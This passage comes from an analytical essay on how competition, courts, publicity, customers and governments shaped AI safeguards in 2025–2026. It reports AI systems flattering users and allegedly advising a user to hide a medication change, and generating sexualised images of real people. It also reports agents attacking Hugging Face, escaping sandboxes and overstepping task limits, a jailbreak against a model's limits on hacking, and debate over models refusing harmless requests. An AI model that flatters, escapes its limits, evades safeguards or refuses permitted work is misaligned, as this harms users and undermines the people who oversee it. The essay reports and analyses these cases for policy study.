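OpenAI explained that it had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so this weakened other rewards that had limited flattery. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

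Publicity led OpenAI to withdraw the flattering update quickly, and the company also changed its procedure. But the withdrawal only restored the previous version of GPT-4o. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update came out, so whatever his parents object to in ChatGPT was already there. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for most of the next ten months. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) describes a suit in which Bowen Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o advised her to reduce her epilepsy medicine and hide this from her doctors. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, the day after she died, under a retirement plan it had announced in January. The company said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention.

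xAI changed more slowly. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in little or no clothing. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. On January 9, xAI restricted the image tool on X to paying subscribers, which left the abuse available for a fee. About five days later it said it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation, so the episode says little about what publicity would have achieved alone. In February, Reuters journalists found that Grok would still sometimes make sexualised images of people who, the journalists told it, had not consented.

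OpenAI had less to lose than xAI by making a correction. Customers had not bought ChatGPT for the April update, and OpenAI had the old version ready to restore. xAI had promoted Grok as able to produce what others refused to, including through a "spicy" mode for generating videos, so a thorough correction meant giving up something it was selling.

Meta's case lies between them. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted the passage after Reuters asked about it. Two weeks later it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and talk of self-harm with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Meta's restrictions became stricter over time, but the company was also about to face trials over children's safety.

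All three faults were easy to demonstrate, because anyone could post a screenshot of a flattering answer or an indecent picture, and a newspaper could print one line of Meta's guidelines. It is harder to demonstrate that a developer skipped a safety test, because there is no output to screenshot.

### Customers who want protection, and customers who don't

Business customers care about some kinds of safety. In 2023, Microsoft promised to pay the damages if anyone sued its commercial customers for copyright infringement over what its AI products wrote, provided the customers used the products' built-in filters and other protections. Other large developers made similar offers. A company that wants this coverage has to keep the protections on, so customer demand for the coverage also supports the safeguards. Developers also sell plans that give a company stricter controls on who can see the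 company's data.

This is evidence that businesses pay for protection against their own losses, but it is little evidence about whether they would pay to protect strangers. Microsoft also lets approved customers apply for weaker content filters, because a hospital or a police force may need a model to discuss things the default filter blocks.

Individual users have sometimes campaigned against a safer product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and advertised the new model as less likely to flatter users. Many users complained that they had lost a friend or a warmer writing partner. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. When it later retired the model, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people, probably the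 ones most attached to the model.

Some of the users' complaint was reasonable, because GPT-4o had a different style as well as a tendency to flatter, and OpenAI had given them no notice. But a developer that follows its customers here would be restoring the flattery that many families blame for their relatives' deaths. Customers showed the same preference in the thumbs-up ratings that spoiled the April update, and in both cases OpenAI was responding to what they said they liked.

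Developers also compete to refuse less. Anthropic advertised its Claude 3 models in March 2024 as less likely than their predecessors to turn down harmless requests. This is usually an improvement, because blocking chemistry homework protects nobody. But a customer sees only that the chatbot refused, and can't easily tell whether the filter was clumsy or careful.

Customer demand and the fear of lawsuits pushed OpenAI in opposite directions within two months in 2025. In October, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, which made it less enjoyable for many people without such problems. He promised to relax the limits and to allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI missed that date and put the plan on hold in March 2026.

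### Military buyers and limits on weapons

Governments are customers too, and some of the clearest demands for fewer limits have come from the Pentagon. Google used to set stricter limits. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

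Google removed those pledges on February 4, 2025, the same day Google DeepMind revised its safety framework. In the accompanying post, Google's executives referred to a global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead it. They meant competition between countries, but Google also stood to win military business. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses a year earlier. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

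Anthropic also sold to the military, but it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, when Anthropic refused to lift these restrictions, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

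In March, the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Such a designation lets the government bar its contractors from using a company's products. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

Anthropic won the first case in August, when a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out about AI policy. It lost the second on September 25, when a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1.

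The panel's reasoning matters beyond this contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, partly because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but they considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the military version of Claude after delivering it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

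On this reasoning, a safeguard trained into a model can be the defect. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could perhaps make the same argument against any of them. In practice the ruling is narrower, because it lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but leaves the rest of the federal government free to buy Anthropic's products.

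On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. His prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018, in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling stands until the court decides.

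Competition gave the Pentagon much of its bargaining power. If Anthropic had been the only company with a suitable model, the Pentagon would have had to accept the two limits or do without the model. Because rivals were willing to sell, the Pentagon could punish Anthropic with little harm to itself. Competition gives power to customers who dislike refusals as well as to those who dislike wrong answers.

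But Anthropic kept these limits in the same week that it abandoned its promise to pause, which does not fit well with the theory that it simply yields to pressure. The keep-or-cut condition can partly explain this, because Anthropic lost some contracts by losing the Pentagon but could have lost most of its customers during a long pause. Its founders may also care more about these two limits than about the promise to pause, or think the limits are easier to defend in public.

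Publicity also helped Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps within days of the break with the Pentagon, while many people criticised OpenAI for stepping in. OpenAI then amended its agreement to make it more explicit that the Pentagon would not use its systems to spy on Americans. Altman conceded that the original deal had looked opportunistic. Customers knew about this safeguard because lawyers were arguing over it and major newspapers were covering the dispute.

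### When each force helps

Courts protect a safeguard best when its absence harms an identifiable user whose conversations were saved. The evidence for this is fairly good for protections for minors, though most of those protections came after someone had died. Courts offer much less protection to people hurt by a user's crime, at least until judges rule on OpenAI's defence in the shooting cases. In the Pentagon case, a court upheld the punishment of a company for keeping a safeguard.

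Publicity works faster than a lawsuit, and can work within days if the company can easily reverse its mistake. It had the least effect where the embarrassing behaviour was part of what the company was selling. It may also push a developer to loosen a safeguard, since screenshots of a chatbot refusing something silly are popular too.

Customers are less dependable than courts or reputation. They defend safeguards that protect them from losses, but oppose those that stop them from getting what they want, such as a flattering companion or a model for military surveillance. More competition makes both kinds of customer harder to ignore. The ranking either gave a safeguard credit for customer demand or gave it none, but some safeguards should have lost points because customers oppose them. Examples include a misuse classifier that annoys security engineers and, more strongly, a limit on military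 use.

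## Do governments drop the same kinds of safeguards?

The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, but governments also write safeguards themselves. They watch other governments much as developers watch each other, and the keep-or-cut condition can be adapted to them. A government that cared only about its own country would keep a rule if the harm it prevented at home were at least as large as the business and military advantage the country gave up.

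A democratic government has a reason to protect its own citizens even when a developer can ignore them, because they can vote it out. In the earlier invented example, an outside test cost a developer $65 million in a fast race and prevented $500 million of harm. If 30 per cent of that harm would fall on the country's own people, requiring the test saves them $150 million, which is more than the test costs. If the country is small and only 5 per cent would fall on them, the saving is $25 million, and a selfish government would let its developer skip the test. We should therefore expect small countries with promising AI companies to be among the most reluctant to regulate. France is not very small, but its change of mind after Mistral appeared fits this prediction.

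A government can also make every developer in the country wait at once. The developers then don't lose customers to each other, so a rule may hurt the national industry much less than the same precaution would hurt one company acting alone. The industry can still lose customers to foreign developers, but the closest rivals of the leading American developers are mostly American, so the United States should lose fairly little by delaying.

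Real politicians also want votes and donations, and they depend on officials who can write workable rules. A government may therefore drop a safeguard for reasons that have little to do with other countries.

### Which public rules went and which stayed

If governments follow the ranking, they are likely to drop approval and testing rules first, because those delay products, and to keep disclosure rules that cost companies little for longer. They are also likely to keep protections for children, because parents vote, and for national security, which is the state's equivalent of a company's own assets.

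| Kind of rule | Repealed, blocked or loosened | Delayed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or testing before release | California's SB 1047; New York's ban on unsafe releases; Colorado's testing duties | EU duties for high-risk uses; Britain's frontier bill | China's security assessments; EU risk evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models | Audits under the White House accord (voluntary, and not tied to release) |
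| Disclosure | Reports to the US government under the 2023 order | – | EU documentation duties for general-purpose models | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; China's labelling rules |
| Liability | The EU's AI liability directive | – | Ordinary negligence law | EU product liability rules that cover software |
| Protection of children | None known | – | American state laws on minors | California's law on companion chatbots; an EU ban on AI-made child abuse images |
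| National security | US limits on selling H200 chips to China | – | US ban on selling China the most advanced chips | The order on Claude Fable 5; US limits on renting chips abroad |

The first and fourth rows fit the prediction fairly well. But the table leaves out many laws, and several entries in the first column never took effect, so in those cases governments gave up planned protections rather than working ones.

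### The 2023 executive order and the American institute

One early repeal doesn't fit the ranking well. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. Reporting is cheap and doesn't delay a release, so under the ranking the rule should have lasted. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

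The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its election platform the previous July, so DeepSeek's release of R1 on the same day as the repeal can't have caused it. The platform accused the order of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas on AI. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a new order that made American dominance in AI official policy. Competing was therefore a declared aim, but the election explains the difference between the two governments better, because Biden's government had also faced Chinese rivals and it wrote the reporting rule.

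The US government kept its AI Safety Institute, which was founded to study the dangers of AI, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI later tested DeepSeek's models. Kraus reports that it now also has the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Britain's institute had changed its name and dropped bias from its work four months earlier. Both institutes kept testing whether models could help with hacking or biological weapons, which threaten the state as well as the public. Competition doesn't easily explain why Britain dropped bias in particular, since studying it doesn't delay any product. In the American case, Kraus points to some Republicans' belief that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy.

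### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers a closer comparison, because the same governor decided on two bills a year apart. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost even if people used them for harmless purposes. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

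In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires companies to disclose dangers and protects whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or let the state stop a release. He had earlier vetoed a bill that could have delayed a product, and competition had, if anything, become fiercer since then. But he may have been following the advice of an expert panel he convened after the veto, which recommended an emphasis on transparency.

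New York then made a similar change within a single law. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the final act dropped the ban. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Illinois legislators also took up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

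These states did not race each other to the bottom. A developer can't escape such a law just by moving its headquarters, as companies once escaped New York's limits by getting a New Jersey charter. It would also have to give up customers in some of the country's largest markets. New York instead copied much of California's text, and Carruthers and Lamoreaux found this kind of imitation to be more common than races.

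### Efforts to override state laws

The technology industry has put more effort into getting Washington to override the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws.

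The White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are already invalid where they conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that these documents are not statutes. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

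Pressure may have led Colorado to weaken its AI law even without a federal statute. Governor Jared Polis signed a broad AI law in 2024 and later supported a federal ban on such laws. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the Colorado law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". As in California and New York, the surviving rules mostly required disclosure.

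Connecticut's governor signed the state's broad AI bill even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had opposed it and asked him to veto it.

A bipartisan draft bill in Congress in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which two of the draft's sponsors introduced in July, would stop states from adding requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The new state laws mainly cover these subjects, so disclosure may be less secure than the table suggests. The bill would leave state protections for minors in place, and Trump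 had also asked Congress to spare child safety laws in his December order.

CCIA's main argument is cost. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but more than nine-tenths of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes the more modest and believable argument that conflicting state rules burden small companies most. He gives the example of laws that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it may keep to do so.

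### The EU's delays

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI get evidence from developers and, in some cases, let courts presume that the developer's fault caused the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among governments and members of the European Parliament. Without the directive, claims against developers will be harder to prove, especially for diffuse harm. But the EU had already passed a broader product liability directive, which makes manufacturers of defective software pay for injuries even if they were not negligent. Member states must apply it from December 9, 2026. It covers bystanders as well as customers, so it replaces part of what the Commission dropped.

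The Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. From August 2026, companies would have had to assess risks, document their systems and check that the systems met the law's requirements before selling them. These duties now start in December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and in August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The Omnibus left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

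Administrative difficulty is a simpler explanation than competition for Europe's choice to relax its high-risk rules before its rules on general-purpose models. The technical standards companies need to comply with the high-risk rules were late, and some countries had not appointed authorities to enforce those rules. The Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and their code of practice was finished. If Europe had been trying to catch up with American and Chinese developers, we might expect it to have relaxed the general-purpose rules first.

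Competition could still explain this in another way. The high-risk rules burden thousands of European banks, hospitals and manufacturers, while the rules for general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies, with Mistral as the main exception. A government that wanted to help its own industry might make the same choice. Before the Omnibus, some European leaders had also asked for delay, including Sweden's prime minister, who wanted to pause the act's rollout.

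### Britain, China and the missing bill

Britain's Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It kept delaying the bill and had not introduced it by autumn 2026. Meanwhile, it published a plan for using AI to increase growth. Because ministers had not introduced the bill, there is very little evidence of their reasons for delaying it. British governments may have feared driving away investment, angering Washington or writing a law that would soon be out of date.

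Britain and the United States also refused to sign the statement on AI ethics at the Paris summit in February 2025. That June, the G7's leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety", according to Kraus, although the group's 2023 code of conduct had covered testing for biological threats. Such statements take almost no effort to keep, so the ranking predicts that they would last. But they are easy to drop, and a new government can drop them to show that its priorities have changed.

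While trying to catch up with the United States, China has kept a check that can delay a product, the kind of rule the other governments were dropping. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. China also made labels on AI-generated content compulsory in September 2025, and its rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026.

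This is partly because the assessment checks for answers that the Chinese government considers dangerous to itself because they might undermine state power or social stability. The assessment did not make DeepSeek's R1 hard to jailbreak. A state that keeps a testing rule may be doing so to protect its own position, and the test may not protect people elsewhere.

### The order against Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Davison (2026) notes in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* that the order covered foreigners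 living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort users by nationality.

The government was worried about a jailbreak that got around Fable 5's limits on hacking. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak, according to The Tech Portal's *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5* (2026). It argued that such a narrow problem should not lead to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

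The order is the strongest counterexample to the idea that states in a race won't delay their own developers. The US government took a leading American model off the market days after its launch, while Chinese developers kept selling theirs. But the order's terms also fit a competitive motive. It targeted foreigners, and an American planning the same attack would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality. A state that wants to keep a dangerous tool from its rivals will restrict it for much the same reason a company guards its model weights.

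The suspension also gave the government a power it could use again without passing a law. Unlike SB 1047, the order did not set out in advance what a developer had to do to sell its model. By September, Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1.

### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed a safety accord on September 29, two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

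Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force", named with his preferred term for AI, to lead the administration's AI work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

At a meeting on December 3, each company agreed with the administration to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying these controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance, also by January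 31.

Because the six rivals act together, none of them loses much to the others by paying for an auditor. The ability to coordinate rivals is the advantage a government has over a single company, and the administration used it without a law. But none of the announced steps requires a company to wait before releasing a model, and a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. The accord therefore adds safeguards that competition would be unlikely to remove, and leaves out mandatory delays, which need a government most.

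### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In late September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to open a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

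Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Biden and Xi had already agreed to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions.

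Both countries would suffer from a war that a machine started by mistake, and neither gives up much by promising to avoid one, so the condition for states predicts that even fierce rivals will agree here. Limits on training or releasing models would require each side to give up more, and each would need to know that the other was obeying. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

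### How much of this was competition?

Officials have often cited competition as a reason for fewer rules. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary rules so that European companies could carry "our voice and values in the global race of AI". In an interview broadcast on November 8, 2026, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails but would not accept rules that put America in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He added, "China has no guardrails, by the way" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

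Trump's last claim is wrong, because Chinese developers face an assessment before release that American ones do not. He would have had a point if he had limited the claim to the catastrophic risks that worry frontier researchers, since China has few known rules against them. But a government can misjudge a rival and weaken its own safeguards to match, just as a developer can with a competitor clause.

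Rivalry with China doesn't easily explain American chip policy on its own. Chips are probably the most useful thing the United States could withhold from Chinese developers. Yet in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the administration had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, though none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Supporters argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. But a government chiefly afraid of losing to China would be unlikely to relax its chip controls first, and lobbying explains the decision better.

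The Commerce Department tightened the rules again in November, restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips in overseas data centres, although China was no closer to overtaking America than it had been in October.

Lobbying and competition can also reinforce each other. When Mistral warned about compliance costs, it was arguing for both its own commercial interests and the national interest. Industry doesn't always win, as the Senate vote and Connecticut's law showed. It seems to do best when a government already wants a national company to succeed.

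Electoral change explains the American record best. It accounts for the repeal of the 2023 order, and it may now be moving policy the other way. In September, Trump dismissed calls for regulation, saying all America needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)). In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In his interview that week, Trump said he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards. Many of the voters who cited AI and data centres may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than dangerous models, since voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict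 data centres.

Elections explain less outside the United States. France turned against binding rules in 2023, a year before Trump's victory and without a change of president. Kraus therefore treats Trump's influence as only one of several causes, along with rivalry between countries, pressure from industry and growing evidence that AI is useful and profitable.

The new Congress will be a better test, because American politics is changing while competition with China continues. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it so that stronger state laws would stay in force. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. A group of business leaders has asked for more, including government power to halt the deployment of a model that poses a catastrophic risk.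 If competition is what keeps governments from delaying their own developers, the audits should be much easier to pass than the power to halt deployment, even with a Democratic majority.

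## Can a developer restore a delay while rivals keep moving?

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, but developers chose most of that year's other known delays themselves. The ranking lists delay as the first safeguard that competition erodes, so we wouldn't expect a company to start pausing voluntarily just after giving up its promise to pause. Anthropic gave up that promise in February and still held back models or training at least three times that year.

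| When (2026) | Developer | What it held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Access for selected cybersecurity firms; release of Opus 4.7 |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned run until August 28 | Release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 |
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier training environments for several weeks; some hacking tests | Sales of existing models |
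| September–October | OpenAI | Most tool use by its best models in training and testing; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| November–January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new frontier models; full internal use of one model | Smaller research projects; sales of existing models |
| From November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 14 days | Safety and security research with the same model |

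### Anthropic's four months with Mythos

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos only to cybersecurity firms so that they could fix widely used software before attackers had a similar tool, as thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos*. OpenAI, its closest rival, gave the less capable GPT-5.4-Cyber a similarly limited release the same month, according to thezvi's *AI #164*. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic or reached the same conclusion about the danger. Either way, Anthropic lost less by waiting than it would have if OpenAI had sold its model to everyone.

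Anthropic's business grew quickly while its best model, Mythos, was off the market. thezvi's *AI #163* puts its annual revenue rate at $9 billion at the start of the year, $19 billion at the end of February and $30 billion by early April. Customers were buying its other models, and they might have bought more if Mythos had been on sale. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) still placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting".

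Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that by holding Mythos back from February to June, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the software newsletter Tech Trenches. He was defending the company's record, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Two weeks later, Anthropic said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because of its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a narrower pause, in which the company suspended some hacking tests and "higher-risk" environments for reinforcement learning, where a model learns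 by trial and error.

*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. The August pause may have delayed later models, but it did not keep OpenAI's main product of the year off the market for long.

OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after another agent got out of its sandbox. According to the Press Trust of India, the company stopped all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. Days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

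Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected outsiders, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because businesses want agents that follow instructions. It has since referred to system cards for GPT-6.2, so it seems to have skipped one version and moved on to the next.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) from November to January. He said the company wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

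Besides changing dates, Anthropic reassigned staff. It had already transferred dozens of people from the teams that make its models more capable to safety and security work, and was transferring over 100 more, including some senior technical leaders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, gives a total of about 5,300 employees, so 100 people are about 2 per cent of the company. They are a larger share of the teams they left, whose work a rival would most like Anthropic to neglect. Mathur reports that Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

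The company also paused public releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and limited internal use of one model while it ran more tests. But it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay, and both stayed on sale. Smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

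Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, it would be giving up nearly half of it. The loss is larger still if models are improving faster than they used to. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a delay of 8 to 18 weeks would have before. (METR's estimate is hard to check because, as Tech Trenches notes, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.)

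The 14-day wait probably sets Anthropic back much less. During those two weeks, Anthropic won't use a newly trained frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Its researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. Amodei described the wait as an experiment.

### What rivals did while Anthropic waited

Google has kept releasing models. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site and was mocking Amodei's essay, so its count needs confirmation, but Rojas also reports that Google and OpenAI have kept releasing frequent updates. There is no sign that Google delayed a training run in response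 to Anthropic's announcement.

It is too early to say whether Anthropic has lost any customers because of the November delay. The delayed model would not have been on sale by December, so customers will notice only if the next Claude arrives late in 2027 and a competitor has something better.

Anthropic's earlier sales are also weak evidence of how a delay affects a developer. Its revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which thezvi considered disappointing for a company that had been growing so fast. He attributed Anthropic's struggles relative to OpenAI that quarter to unpopular Claude models, concerns about how Anthropic stored customers' data, and the strength of GPT-6 Astra, rather than to paused training. By the time Anthropic decided to delay pretraining, it had released Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available.

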